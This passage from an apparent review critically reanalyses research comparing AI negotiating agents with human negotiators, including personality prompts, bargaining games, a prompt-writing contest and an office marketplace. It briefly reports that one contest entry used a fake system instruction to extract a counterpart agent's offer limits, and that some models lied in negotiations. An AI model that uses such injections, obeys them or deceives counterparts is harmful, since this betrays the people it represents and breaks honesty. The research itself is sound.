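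GPT-4o mini had twice as many disputes as the other models, which also affects the comparison between them. Again counting both parties as independent, a true correlation of .10 would be significant about 89 percent of the time with 500 disputes, but 61 percent with 250. GPT-4o mini may therefore have more significant effects than Gemini partly because it had more disputes. Kwon and colleagues rank GPT-4o mini as the model least like people, largely because it shows effects where people show none.

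### Comparing the effects directly

An effect that is significant in models but not in people is not necessarily larger in models. The two estimates need a direct comparison:

*z* = (effect in people − effect in model) / √(SE²people + SE²model)

SE is the standard error, which measures how much an estimate would vary from sample to sample. A *z* above about 2 or below about −2 is significant at the usual threshold.

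The *p*-value for agreeableness and people's scores implies a standard error of about 1.67, while the models' standard errors are roughly between 0.6 and 0.9. Comparing each model's effect with the effect in people gives a *z* of about 2.9 for GPT-4o mini, 2.7 for Gemini and 1.8 for Claude. This is good evidence that agreeableness lowered the first two models' scores more than it lowered people's, and weaker evidence for Claude. The comparison assumes that a unit of assigned agreeableness is equivalent to a unit on a person's questionnaire, which nobody has established.

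The difference between people and models is less clear for neuroticism's effect on acceptance, with *z* about −1.8 for GPT-4o mini, −2.2 for Claude and −2.3 for Gemini. Neuroticism was the only trait that predicted acceptance in people, so its effect was also the most likely to look different from the models' by chance. The claim that neuroticism affects acceptance only in people is therefore weakly supported.

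The opposite mistake is to treat two non-significant effects as agreement. Kwon and colleagues count Claude and Gemini as similar to people in competitive reciprocity because they found no significant trait effects in any of the three. But the human estimate for agreeableness, −3.12, has a confidence interval from about −9 to 3, which is compatible with a large effect, a small one or none. In the appendix, Claude's effect is −3.39 and significant, so by their method Claude would differ from people, even though the two estimates are almost the same.

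We can also ignore significance and check whether each trait's effect has the same direction in people and in a model. Leaving out coefficients that repeat each other, the direction matches in 44 of 70 cases for GPT-4o mini (63 percent), 38 of 70 for Gemini (54 percent) and 31 of 64 for Claude (48 percent). Chance would give 50 percent. By this count, GPT-4o mini is the most like people, though it was the least like them in the earlier comparison. The human estimates are so imprecise that many of their directions are probably wrong, so even a model that imitated people perfectly would match in well under 100 percent of cases. The ranking of the three models depends on the method, and these data don't support any particular order.

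### Agreeableness and the price of an apology

The effect of agreeableness on the models' scores also depends partly on how Kwon and colleagues set up the simulation. In KODIS, agreeable people gave more points to the apology (a coefficient of 2.13, *p* = .02), so Kwon and colleagues made the apology more important to agreeable models. They assigned the importance of the other issues at random.

Agreeableness can change a model's score without changing its behavior. For example, two buyers who each get half the refund and have the seller's review removed, but receive no apology, could score differently if they differ in agreeableness.

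| Issue | What the buyer got | Points, less agreeable buyer | Points, more agreeable buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | Half | 50 | 45 |
| Review | All | 30 | 25 |
| Apology | Nothing | 20 | 30 |
| Score | | 55 | 47.5 |

The agreeable buyer scores 7.5 points lower for the same deal. If sellers apologised readily but refused refunds, the agreeable buyer would score higher. The size and direction of this effect therefore depend on how often the models obtained apologies.

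A loss that comes from the scoring would not benefit the partner, which may be why agreeable copies of GPT-4o mini and Gemini lost points that their partners did not clearly gain. The partners of agreeable Claude copies did gain, so Claude's results are the best evidence of the three that agreeable models give more away. Even with Claude, the built-in link may have affected the negotiation itself, because the models were prompted to press harder on the issues that mattered most to them.

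The comparison with people still has some value, since agreeable people also valued apologies more and didn't score lower. But the link between agreeableness and valuing apologies was only a loose tendency among people, while the researchers made it a rule for the models. Rescoring every deal with the same weights for everyone would show how much of the effect comes from how the negotiators behave.

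### Selfish proposers and spiteful responders

*When Artificial Minds Negotiate* (Ferraz, Olah and colleagues, 2025) used the ultimatum game to compare 17 small and medium-sized open models with 4,166 people from an earlier German study. It examined the "dark factor" of personality, a general tendency to pursue one's own interests at other people's expense. Psychologists regard this tendency as the common core of traits such as Machiavellianism, narcissism and sadism.

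In this version of the game, the proposer has 40 euros and must offer either an equal split or 32 euros for themselves and 8 for the responder. The responder can refuse, which leaves both with nothing. All responders faced the unfair offer. Each model's prompt described a person at one of five levels of the dark factor, from someone who puts fairness before personal gain to someone who pursues their own interests ruthlessly. The models made more than 400,000 decisions.

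As proposers, the models showed the same trend as people, but more strongly. Their share of fair offers fell from 91 percent at the lowest trait level to 17 percent at the highest. Among people grouped into five levels by their questionnaire scores, it fell from 90 to 34 percent. The share fell for all 17 models.

Among human responders, acceptance of the unfair offer fell by 76 percentage points from the group with the lowest dark-factor scores to the group with the highest. The models showed no such decline, accepting 69 percent of the time at the lowest level, 92 percent at the middle level and 75 percent at the highest. The level in the prompt explained 37 percent of the variation in the models' decisions as proposers but only 4 percent as responders. Which model was playing explained 42 percent of the variation in responders' decisions.

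Someone who cares only about money should accept 8 euros instead of nothing, but people with high dark-trait scores often refused, probably because the trait also includes a readiness to hurt others, even at a loss to oneself. Ferraz and colleagues had predicted that people and models with higher scores would accept more often. They report this pattern for people in the conclusion of their 2025 paper, although the paper's figures show the reverse.

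In the later journal version, *When artificial minds negotiate* (Ferraz, Olah and colleagues, 2026), the models made fair offers 49 percent of the time overall and people 81 percent. This gap is not a sign that the models are more selfish, although Ferraz, Olah and colleagues take it as one, because they made all five levels of dark personality equally common in the models, whereas very dark personalities are rare among people. Kwon and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing profiles from the human distribution.

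The comparison has other limits. The people played for imaginary money, and dark traits tend to have larger effects when no real money is involved. With real stakes, the human proposers might have differed less from one trait level to the next, which would make the models look even more exaggerated. The people had also come to a website that offered to measure their dark traits, so they may not be typical.

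For the journal version, the researchers also ran a small test of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, with 200 decisions per model in each role. As proposers, both models always made the fair offer at the two lowest levels and never at the other three. The middle level describes someone who balances their own interests with those of others, and such a person would probably make the fair offer at least sometimes. As a responder, GPT-5.1 accepted every offer. These two newer models behaved less like people than the best small models did.

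The prompts changed the responders' explanations much more than their decisions. Across both roles, the word "fairness" appeared in 89 percent of explanations at the lowest level and 9 percent at the highest. Ferraz and colleagues interpret this to mean that the prompts changed the models' reasoning but not their behaviour. However, the models had to state their decision before justifying it, so the explanations may show only how a model defends a choice in character, not how it made the choice.

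The researchers also gave five of the models a more explicit prompt, which told dark responders that 8 euros is better than nothing and fair-minded ones that they felt compelled to punish greed. With the original prompt, the average correlation between the dark factor and acceptance in these five models was −.29, close to the −.31 found in people. With the explicit prompt, it was +.46. The models followed the researchers' description of how a selfish person responds to an unfair offer, but real selfish people tend to be more likely to reject one.

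## How models' moves differ from people's whatever the assigned trait

Assigned traits explain only part of how models behave in a dispute. Models still differ clearly from people when researchers ignore the traits and compare whole groups of dialogues.

### Facts first or proposals first

In the jersey disputes that Kwon and colleagues compared, people stated facts more often than they made any other kind of move. They usually opened with facts, such as what they had ordered or what the seller had promised in the listing. Proposals, concessions and talk about interests became more common later, and thanks and apologies tended to come at the end.

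The models relied more on proposals and concessions than people did. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash mostly skipped the factual opening and made proposals from the start. The models generally conceded earlier than people and kept conceding throughout. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was closer to people, stating many facts early on and fewer later. Gemini made many threats and accusations and never appealed to common goals, while GPT-4o mini kept appealing to rules and fairness.

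The models' early concessions may not mean that they were more willing to give way, since their prompt required a compromise whenever they rejected an offer. People also had to wait eight messages before making a formal offer, whereas Kwon and colleagues describe the models as free to make one at any turn. The coding scheme defines a concession as a change of position in response to a proposal, so a model that receives proposals earlier has more chances to concede early.

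Kwon and colleagues also report that the mix of moves hardly varied with personality, in either people or models. Their comparison makes the mix look more uniform than it was, because it compares disputants who are high on one trait with disputants who are high on another, and someone who is both agreeable and extraverted counts in both groups. Their regressions are a better test because they use the full range of each trait. In Gemini, each additional level of extraversion raised the share of proposals by 2.1 percentage points, or about 11 points between the lowest and highest of the six levels. The share of all cooperative moves rose by only 0.1 points per level.

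### Answering the other side

The models reciprocated cooperative moves more consistently than people did. People were less predictable and more often answered competitive moves with their own, though GPT-4o mini also reacted strongly to competitive moves and escalated readily. Claude rarely escalated and usually answered a threat or an appeal to rules with a milder move.

All three models resembled people in one respect, escalating more as sellers than as buyers. The gap was about 17 percentage points among people, 22 in GPT-4o mini, 14 in Claude and 7 in Gemini. By comparison, each one-level increase in agreeableness lowered Claude's escalation rate by only about 2.5 points. A simulated disputant's side is therefore the first thing to know when predicting its behavior, ahead of its personality.

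The escalation rates are hard to interpret because each model argued only with a copy of itself. GPT-4o mini may escalate readily with anyone, or it may do so because its partner, another GPT-4o mini, has already made the conversation hostile. Claude's restraint may likewise depend on having a restrained partner.

### Words, anger and the mix of strategies

An earlier paper by the same group, *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue*, covers more kinds of behaviour. It uses four kinds of measure to compare the human jersey disputes with 250 disputes from each of four models.

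- Word use: how much of the text falls into ten categories of words. Six categories relate to dispute strategies, such as politeness and power, and four to the dispute more generally, such as money.
- Language matching: how closely a speaker's wording follows the partner's.
- Anger: a program scores the anger in each message, and the researchers compare both its rise and fall and its total amount.
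- Strategy: the mix of interests, rights, power and the other types of move.

For each measure, the researchers calculated a gap between the model and people, with 0 as the best score. For scale, the last column below gives the human average for language matching and amount of anger, and the average difference between two human disputes for the other rows.

| Gap from people | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Human baseline |
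|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words about strategy | .041 | .040 | .046 | .036 | .179 |
| Words about the dispute | .021 | .043 | .021 | .053 | .128 |
| Language matching | .004 | .011 | .007 | .014 | .311 |
| Course of anger | .195 | .465 | .363 | .345 | .86 |
| Amount of anger | .183 | .186 | .367 | .212 | .286 |
| Mix of strategies | .103 | .125 | .018 | .102 | .127 |

GPT-4.1 came closest to people in language matching and in both measures of anger, and Claude came closest in strategy. All 24 gaps between the models and people are statistically significant, but some are tiny. The gaps in language matching, for instance, are 1 to 5 percent of the human average.

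The strategy gap needs some explanation. The researchers first measure how different the mix of moves is in any two disputes, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). They then calculate

strategy gap = |average difference between a model dispute and a human dispute − average difference between two human disputes|

Suppose there are only two human disputes and two kinds of move. One dispute is 80 percent facts and 20 percent proposals, the other is 40 percent facts and 60 percent proposals, and the difference between them is .12. A model dispute with 10 percent facts and 90 percent proposals differs from the first by .40 and from the second by .09, or .24 on average. Subtracting the .12 difference between the human disputes gives the model a gap of .12, about the same as GPT-4.1 mini's.

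A model can score well on this measure without behaving like people. In the example, people average 60 percent facts. A model that used exactly 60 percent in every dispute would have a gap of .09, because it would be closer to each of the two human disputes than they are to each other. A model that always used 25 percent would have a gap of about .001. Claude's score of .018 is therefore weak evidence by itself. But Claude's average proportions of moves, including facts and power, were also close to people's, so the resemblance is probably real.

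Claude appears to express much more anger than people do, which is surprising because it rarely escalates. The paper reports that the models expressed more anger than people, and adding Claude's gap to the human average of .29 gives .65, compared with .47 for GPT-4.1.

The way anger was scored may partly explain this result. In a Claude dialogue printed in the paper, the buyer thanks the seller for offering to remove a review, gives up the refund and politely asks for an apology. The program gave this message an anger score of .87, but gave only .15 to a message in which the seller refuses to apologise. It may be scoring mentions of damaged reputations and hurtful reviews as anger. These topics come from the scenario, and Claude may mention them more often.

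### Walkouts and variety

The models also differed widely in how their disputes ended.

| Group | Average rounds (standard deviation) | Walked away | Average difference in score between the parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.5 (1.6) | 13% | 33.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.3 (1.4) | 0% | 34.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.6 (3.1) | 22% | 19.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 8.3 (3.9) | 18% | 25.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.6 (3.1) | 53% | 13.5 |

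Gemini negotiated the longest but still walked away from about half its disputes. The paper suggests that Gemini's small difference in score may reflect overly balanced deals. But if the walkouts count as ties, the average difference in its completed deals would be about 29 points, which is not especially balanced.

The models varied less than people in how anger developed, even though their assigned personalities varied about as much as people's. A likely reason is that people also differ in mood, experience and patience, which a list of adjectives leaves out. The 248 human disputes involved hundreds of different people, while each set of simulated disputes came from a single model. However, GPT-4.1's disputes varied about twice as much in length as people's did.

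### House prices and coloured chips

Other bargaining experiments, without assigned traits, help show which of these differences depend on the jersey dispute. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), 216 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone, while the other colours had a different, private value for each player. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro then played the same games from the same starting positions, in all-model groups.

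In the version with three colours, GPT-4o achieved 62 percent of the largest possible gain and people achieved 59 percent, but they traded differently. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for, and other people often refused. The models sometimes offered as many as five chips for one and proposed more trades that would lose them money than people did, and other models usually accepted. The baseline prompts followed the instructions given to people and did not include an order to compromise like the one in the jersey negotiation, so that order can't be the only reason models concede.

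*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) used a house sale in which the seller would accept as little as $225,000 and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. The median price among people was $230,000, halfway between the two limits. Four small OpenAI models each played both sides 100 times. With GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, the median price was $225,000, which gave the buyer the entire surplus. The medians were about $226,300 for o4-mini and $228,500 for GPT-4.1 nano. Sellers often revealed their lowest acceptable price early, against instructions.

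The same model that gave everything away as a seller held firm as a buyer, so these models weren't simply soft negotiators. Shah and colleagues call GPT-4.1 mini's buyer over-compliant because it conceded so smoothly, but it usually paid the lowest price the seller could accept.

Their evidence about the timing of concessions is weaker than their evidence about prices. They fitted a curve to each side's offers:

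offer = *d* + *b* tanh(*ax* − *c*)

Here *x* is the turn, *b* determines how far the negotiator moves, *a* determines how abruptly, and *c* determines when. The negotiations averaged only five or six turns, which is very little data for estimating four numbers. *d* is better understood as the middle of a negotiator's range than as an opening offer, which is how Shah and colleagues treat it. Its median was $230,500 for human buyers and $229,500 for human sellers, and buyers would be unlikely to open by offering more than sellers were asking.

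Shah and colleagues then strengthened or weakened the position of one or both sides by changing the alternatives to a deal and the time pressure. They conclude that models ignore bargaining power. GPT-4o mini settled at $225,000 in all six situations when the prompt included details about the house. But with those details, GPT-4.1 mini's buyers paid less when they were strong ($230,000) than when they were weak ($233,800), as expected. Without the details, the price was $225,000 in both situations. The details therefore affected GPT-4.1 mini's price more than bargaining power did.

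Some evidence also suggests that models reach agreement more readily than people. Vaccaro and Curhan cite experiments on supply contracts by Kirshner and colleagues (2026) in which models behaved much like people but closed more deals. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) describes a study by Chen and Huang in which model suppliers bargaining with human retailers reproduced many human patterns, but behaved stably only after being given a minimum acceptable profit. Not all models agree readily, since Gemini walked out many times in the jersey dispute.

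### Newer models against trained students

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on exercises from business-school negotiation courses. In a job negotiation with several issues, 23 pairs of students averaged 87 percent of the largest possible joint gain. Pairs of GPT-5 agents averaged 96 percent, and Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 also did significantly better than the students. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 80 percent and GPT-4.1 81 percent, both significantly worse than the students. After the researchers added steps for tracking the negotiation and planning each round, no model did significantly worse than the students.

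GPT-5 also bargained directly with students. In a property sale it took 60 percent of the surplus, so it didn't give everything away as the small models did in the house sale. But GPT-5 was always the buyer, a role in which those models also did well. In another job negotiation, where the roles varied, GPT-5 got 46 percent, which was not reliably different from the students' 54 percent.

Therefore, not every newer model tends to give away too much. It is less clear whether newer models still make proposals before establishing the facts, because these results concern the final deals, and the comparisons of timing used models from 2024 and the first half of 2025.

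### When a steady difference counts as a trait

Claude 3.7 Sonnet escalated less than GPT-4o mini across hundreds of disputes, though no one had assigned it a calmer personality. The disputes were all about the same jersey, so this difference may not be a general trait. Vaccaro and Curhan also warn that an agent's outward warmth or dominance does not necessarily reflect the kind of stable disposition people have.

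*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes three tests for whether a behaviour is a model's trait and applies them to records of 80 models doing tasks such as software engineering, research and dialogue.

- Stability: if researchers split a model's runs on one task in half, the two halves should give similar results (a reliability of at least .7).
- Consistency: models that show more of the behaviour on one task should tend to show more of it on others (an average correlation of at least .3).
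- Discrimination: differences between models should account for at least 10 percent of the variation that remains after adjusting for the task and the software running the agent.

Of 318 features of behaviour and language, 79 passed all three tests. Models can therefore have trait-like habits, though not necessarily in bargaining. These 79 features formed six broader dimensions, such as planfulness, and the dimensions had little relation to the models' Big Five scores.

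The jersey disputes provide useful evidence on stability and discrimination but none on consistency, because they all involve the same situation. Results from other games suggest that consistency will be the hardest test. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) had ten open models play five games. One was Chicken, in which each player does best by daring while the other backs down, but both do badly if both dare. Granite 4.1 8B dared 96 percent of the time, while the smaller and larger versions of the same model never did. Yet most Granite models cooperated in a game where two competing firms choose how much to produce.

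Which of two models closes more deals can depend on whether they are buying or selling. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro closed more deals than Gemini 2.5 Flash as a buyer (97 percent versus 86 percent) but fewer as a seller (92 percent versus 95 percent).

Dishonesty in *PieArena* looks somewhat more like a trait, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 lied more than o4-mini in both settings. But when the negotiation was only about price, the share of lies rose from 23 to 50 percent for Claude and from 6 to 47 percent for o4-mini, so the difference between them nearly vanished.

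A proper test would have each model bargain without an assigned personality, in both roles, against the same set of partners and in several kinds of negotiation. Repeating every pairing would separate a model's own tendency from its reaction to a particular partner. Elfenbein and colleagues needed twins to repeat pairings with people. Mammadli and colleagues needed about 150 runs per pairing to detect differences between models reliably, but their games lasted one round, so longer negotiations may need a different number.

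The number of situations matters as well as the number of runs. If a model's escalation rates in any two situations correlated at .3, its average over six situations would correlate at about .72 with its average over six new ones. That would justify calling escalation a trait. If the correlation between situations were near zero, researchers could say only that Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely escalates when it argues with a copy of itself about a jersey.

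## Evidence from competitions and marketplaces

In the bargaining experiments so far, researchers wrote the models' personalities, usually as lists of adjectives. People who send an agent to bargain for them write their own instructions, which tend to mix a manner of speaking with tactics and price limits. Two 2025 projects tested such instructions, one in a competition and the other in an office marketplace where people traded their own belongings.

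### A contest between prompts

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. The contest took place in February 2025, according to Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*. In a preliminary round, 254 agents bargained over the price of a used table. In the final round, 197 agents bargained over a used chair, an employment contract and a rental contract. The two contracts covered several issues, which allowed for integrative bargaining. In each exercise, every agent met every other agent twice, once in each role, for a total of 180,098 negotiations across both rounds.

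Every agent ran on GPT-4o mini. Before each entrant's prompt, the researchers added a standard instruction telling the model to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation and to base its behaviour entirely on the advice that followed. In pilot tests, this instruction made the agents follow their prompts much more closely. The contest therefore measured how prompts affect negotiation when little else influences the model's behaviour, and it provides little evidence about how GPT-4o mini bargains by default.

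In the price negotiations, an agent's result was the difference between the agreed price and its best alternative, such as buying the same chair from a used furniture store, or zero if there was no deal. In the contract negotiations, an agent could earn up to 3,500 points, and it got 500 if the talks failed. The prizes also depended on the joint result, the impression left on the other agent and the number of messages. Entrants knew this, so some had a reason to write friendly prompts even if they thought friendliness would get them worse deals.

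### Warmth and dominance

The researchers described each prompt by its warmth and dominance instead of the Big Five. They defined warmth as being friendly and sympathetic and showing understanding of the other side's needs, and dominance as acting assertively and advocating one's own interests. The two dimensions come from the interpersonal circumplex, which psychologists use to describe how people treat one another. An agent can score high on both, for example by being friendly while refusing to lower its price.

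This scheme may suit bargaining better than the Big Five in one respect, because it separates friendliness from assertiveness, while extraversion combines sociability with assertiveness. However, it has no obvious place for conscientiousness.

GPT-4.5 scored each prompt from 0 to 100 on each dimension. One of the researchers independently rated a fifth of the prompts, and the two sets of scores agreed well (.78 for warmth and .76 for dominance, where 1 is perfect agreement).

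These scores measure what the prompt emphasises, and the agent could behave quite differently. The scoring instructions also gave some bargaining techniques, setting anchors and using one's alternatives, as examples of dominance, so a perfectly polite prompt with sound advice about opening offers could score as dominant. One example of warmth was advice on improving the other side's satisfaction, which was also one of the outcomes.

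The prompts did affect how the agents wrote. Agents whose prompts scored 50 points higher on warmth asked about one more question every five messages and expressed thanks about one more time every seven. Agents whose prompts scored 50 points higher on dominance expressed less gratitude, and their negotiations had about two more messages. The researchers did not measure how quickly or how far the agents conceded.

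A printed example shows what a very warm prompt could produce. "Mr. Nice Guy", which scored 95 for warmth and 20 for dominance, was selling the chair and opened at $100. The buyer mentioned a similar chair in a shop for $120 and asked for a price closer to that, even though it was higher than the opening price. Mr. Nice Guy went down to $90, then $85, and accepted $80 "as a gesture of goodwill".

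### More deals on slightly worse terms

The table shows how an agent's own result differed when its prompt scored 50 points higher on warmth or dominance. The differences are calculated from the regressions by Vaccaro and colleagues. The figures for all negotiations include the ones that failed. An asterisk marks *p* < .05.

| Negotiation | Average result | Warmth, all | Warmth, deals only | Dominance, all | Dominance, deals only |
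|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | $37 | +$6.0* | −$6.0* | −$1.0 | +$0.5 |
| Chair | $28 | +$3.0* | −$1.0 | +$3.0* | +$4.0* |
| Employment | 1,634 points | +112* | −33* | +26 | +28* |
| Rental | 1,900 points | +226* | −90* | −17 | +10 |

Warm agents did better overall in all four negotiations, but among completed deals they did worse in three and no better in the fourth. The reason is that they reached more deals:

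average result = *p* × (average result with a deal) + (1 − *p*) × (result without a deal)

where *p* is the share of negotiations that end in a deal. In the rental negotiation *p* was .63 and the average result was 1,900 points. Since a failure paid 500, completed deals must have averaged about 2,720. An agent whose prompt was 50 points warmer earned about 90 points less per deal but 226 more overall, which is possible only if it reached a deal about 76 percent of the time.

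The advantage of warmth therefore depends on how much negotiators lose when they fail to reach a deal. In the chair negotiation, a deal gave the two sides a combined gain of about $80, so some price would always leave both better off than their alternatives. In the contract negotiations, too, a typical deal was worth far more than no deal. If some of the negotiations had offered no deal that benefited both sides, an agent that agreed readily could have lost money by accepting bad terms. Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh that warmth may also matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating however coldly the other treats it.

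Vaccaro and colleagues also report that warm agents created more joint value and left their counterparts more satisfied, almost entirely because warm agents reached agreement more often. Completed employment deals were worth about 4,300 points to the two sides combined, with a standard deviation of only about 87, and warmth made no significant difference to that total. Counterpart agents also gave nearly the same satisfaction rating after every completed deal. In the table negotiation, 50 more points of warmth was associated with a rating about half a point higher overall, but only .02 higher among completed deals.

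The satisfaction ratings are also simulated. To check them, the researchers had an AI agent read transcripts of 228 human participants' negotiations and guess how satisfied each person had been. The agent's ratings correlated at .58 with the people's own. This is a reasonable match, but it doesn't show that people would be as indifferent to the terms of a deal as these agents were.

An agent gained more from its counterpart's warmth than from its own in all four negotiations. In the rental negotiation, an agent's score was 6.5 points higher for each point of its counterpart's warmth and 4.6 points higher for each point of its own. Among completed deals, each point of warmth lowered an agent's score by about 1.8 points and raised its counterpart's by about 1.7. This is clearer evidence that warm agents give value away than the jersey disputes provided for GPT-4o mini.

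The evidence on dominance is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Vaccaro and colleagues say that dominant agents tended to cause impasses, but their main regressions show no significant link between dominance and reaching a deal in any of the four negotiations. When they added the counterpart's scores, a more dominant counterpart was associated with fewer deals, but only in the table negotiation. Dominance was linked to a better overall result for the agent itself only in the chair negotiation.

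### What a correlation across entries can show

Because every agent met every other agent, a warm agent can't have done well just by meeting easy opponents. The prompts were written before the bargaining, so the results can't have caused the warmth. But the entrants wrote their own prompts, and warm prompts may have differed from cold ones in other ways. For example, people who knew more about negotiation might have written prompts that were both warmer and better organised. The regressions don't control for the entrants' experience or the other techniques in their prompts.

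The number of negotiations can also make the results look more precise than they are. The final negotiations compare 197 prompts, and running the same prompts a thousand more times would not show whether the warm ones were better for some other reason. Vaccaro and colleagues adjusted their standard errors for the repeated use of each agent, but this doesn't remove differences between the entrants.

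Warmth and dominance together explained less than 1 percent of the variation in the results of single negotiations, but they matter more to someone who will use an agent many times. The published figures imply that the two scores explained about 11 percent of the variation in agents' average results in each of the price negotiations, 27 percent in the employment negotiation and 23 percent in the rental negotiation. Style therefore accounted for a substantial minority of the difference between good and bad agents.

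Some of the most successful agents used techniques that have little to do with style. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), the overall winner, "NegoMate", had to analyse its goals, rank the issues and set walkaway limits in writing before every negotiation. Another agent, "Inject+Voss", sent its counterpart what looked like a system instruction asking for its opening, middle and final offers, and promised that the answers would stay hidden. It was among the best at claiming value but ranked in the bottom 12 percent for the counterpart's satisfaction.

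MIT Sloan contrasts two other entries. "The Art of the Deal" used "ruthless tactics", and many counterparts walked away from it. "Therapist 2.0" had to build rapport first, then use what it learned to get as much value as it could. It did well on every measure except perhaps speed, which the article doesn't mention. MIT Sloan credits its combination of warmth and dominance, but across all the entries, the researchers found no general sign that combining the two added any benefit beyond their separate effects.

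The 157 people who entered both rounds wrote less warm and more dominant prompts, on average, for the final, even though they had seen how their agents performed. They may have misread their results, or drawn lessons about price from the preliminary round, where warm agents got worse terms in the deals they reached.

### Assigning warmth and dominance deliberately

Vaccaro and Curhan propose a method they call personality engineering to get around the problem that entrants choose their own styles. A researcher gives an agent target levels of warmth and dominance, such as 50 out of 100 on each, and then varies the two separately in small steps. Thousands of negotiations would show which combinations produce the best price, the largest joint gain or the most satisfied counterpart, which could easily be three different combinations.

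They argue that people are poorly suited to such an experiment. Two people told to be "somewhat warm and somewhat dominant" will interpret the instruction differently, and few people can stay both very warm and very dominant for long. People also get tired, react to a hostile partner and carry their mood into the next negotiation.

The method could address several questions that human studies have left open. Researchers could pair every combination of warmth and dominance with every other, and test whether a firm negotiator does best against a yielding one, as interpersonal theory suggests. They could repeat this with agents that have strong or weak alternatives to a deal, or have an agent start warm and become firm near the end. They could also run the same negotiations with Big Five or highly Machiavellian profiles, to see whether these traits predict anything that warmth and dominance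 don't.

Vaccaro and Curhan warn about unequal steps and about mistaking an agent's manner for a stable disposition. They also acknowledge that results may differ between models, so they ask for replication with different models and prompts. They don't treat agents as substitutes for people. They suggest using large experiments with agents to find promising patterns, and smaller ones with people to measure where the patterns differ.

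Their claim most in need of testing is that agents hold an assigned style more steadily than people do. In the jersey disputes, GPT-4o mini reacted strongly to competitive moves. In the competition, agents expressed more gratitude when the counterpart's prompt was warm, so their manner depended partly on the counterpart. To test the claim, researchers would need to measure warmth in what the agent writes and concedes. Vaccaro and Curhan recommend human ratings and text analysis, which should work better than their other suggestion of giving the agent a personality questionnaire.

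### An office market with real goods

In December 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran a week-long marketplace that it describes in *Project Deal* (2026). Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Each employee had $100 to spend. The agents then posted items and haggled on the company's Slack without consulting anyone. Afterwards, the employees exchanged the actual goods, including a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls.

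Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, with the same people, goods and instructions. In two of them, including the one with real deals, Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The real market produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and all four together produced 782.

The choice of model affected the results. People whose agent was Opus completed about two more deals than people whose agent was Haiku. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. The average price in the market was $20.05 and the median was $12. A broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was. The agents chose whom to trade with, so Anthropic warns that the estimated price effects may be too high if Opus was also better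 at finding good opportunities.

Aggressive instructions seemed to make little difference. Items from aggressive sellers were 5.2 percentage points more likely to sell (*p* = .43). They also sold for about $6 more, but aggressive sellers had named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Adjusting for this reduced the difference to $0.95 (*p* = .275). Aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more (*p* = .778).

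Anthropic concludes that the model mattered much more than the instructions. It also notes that this conclusion is partly at odds with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, who found that people's prompting strategies affect how their agents perform.

### A random model and a chosen style

The comparison between models is more reliable than the comparison between negotiating styles. Anthropic assigned the models at random, and many people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, so the researchers could compare how both models handled the same person's goods and instructions. But each person chose a style and kept it in all four markets, so the researchers could study style only by comparing different people with different belongings. Claude also read the interviews and classified each person as having asked for aggressive bargaining or not, which puts mild and extreme requests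 in the same group.

As a result, the estimates for style are much less precise. The *p*-value for aggressive buyers implies a 95 percent confidence interval from a saving of about $3.30 per item to an extra cost of about $4.50. This interval includes savings larger than the $2.45 that Opus saved its buyers. Aggressive instructions would have had to save buyers about $5.60 per item, more than a quarter of the average price, for the effect to have an 80 percent chance of being detected.

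A direct test of the difference between the effects of model and style is also inconclusive. Assuming the estimates are independent, *z* is about 1.3 for buyers and 1.1 for sellers, well below the usual threshold of 2. There is good evidence that the model had an effect, but not that its effect was larger than that of style.

The adjustment for asking prices raises a separate problem. Anthropic measured how far up the range between a seller's minimum and asking price each sale ended. Suppose two colleagues are selling identical lamps and would each accept $20. One asks for $30 and gets $25. The other tells the agent to bargain aggressively, asks for $50 and gets $35. Both sales end halfway up the range, so the measure shows no difference, although the second seller earned $10 more. (Anthropic reports the adjusted difference in dollars, but the regression it describes predicts a fraction of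 the range, so the $0.95 is hard to interpret.)

Whether the adjustment is right depends on why the aggressive sellers asked for more. If they were selling more valuable things, the adjustment removes a difference unrelated to style. This is plausible, because a $26 gap in asking prices is larger than the average sale price. But asking for a lot is also one of the main ways to bargain aggressively, and if that is why they asked for more, the adjustment removes part of the effect of style. Both reasons probably contributed to the gap.

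The sellers named these prices before their agents did anything, so the adjusted result only measures whether telling an agent to be aggressive helps when the asking price stays the same. In this market, any benefit was too small or too variable to detect. Anthropic could have tested style as rigorously as it tested the models by keeping each person's goods and prices fixed and switching the instruction between markets.

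### Why style looks decisive in simulations

In the simulations by Keluskar and colleagues, disagreeable adjectives almost eliminated agreements. In Project Deal, people who asked for aggressive agents sold about as many of their items as everyone else. Imprecise estimates could explain the different results, as could several differences between the two settings.

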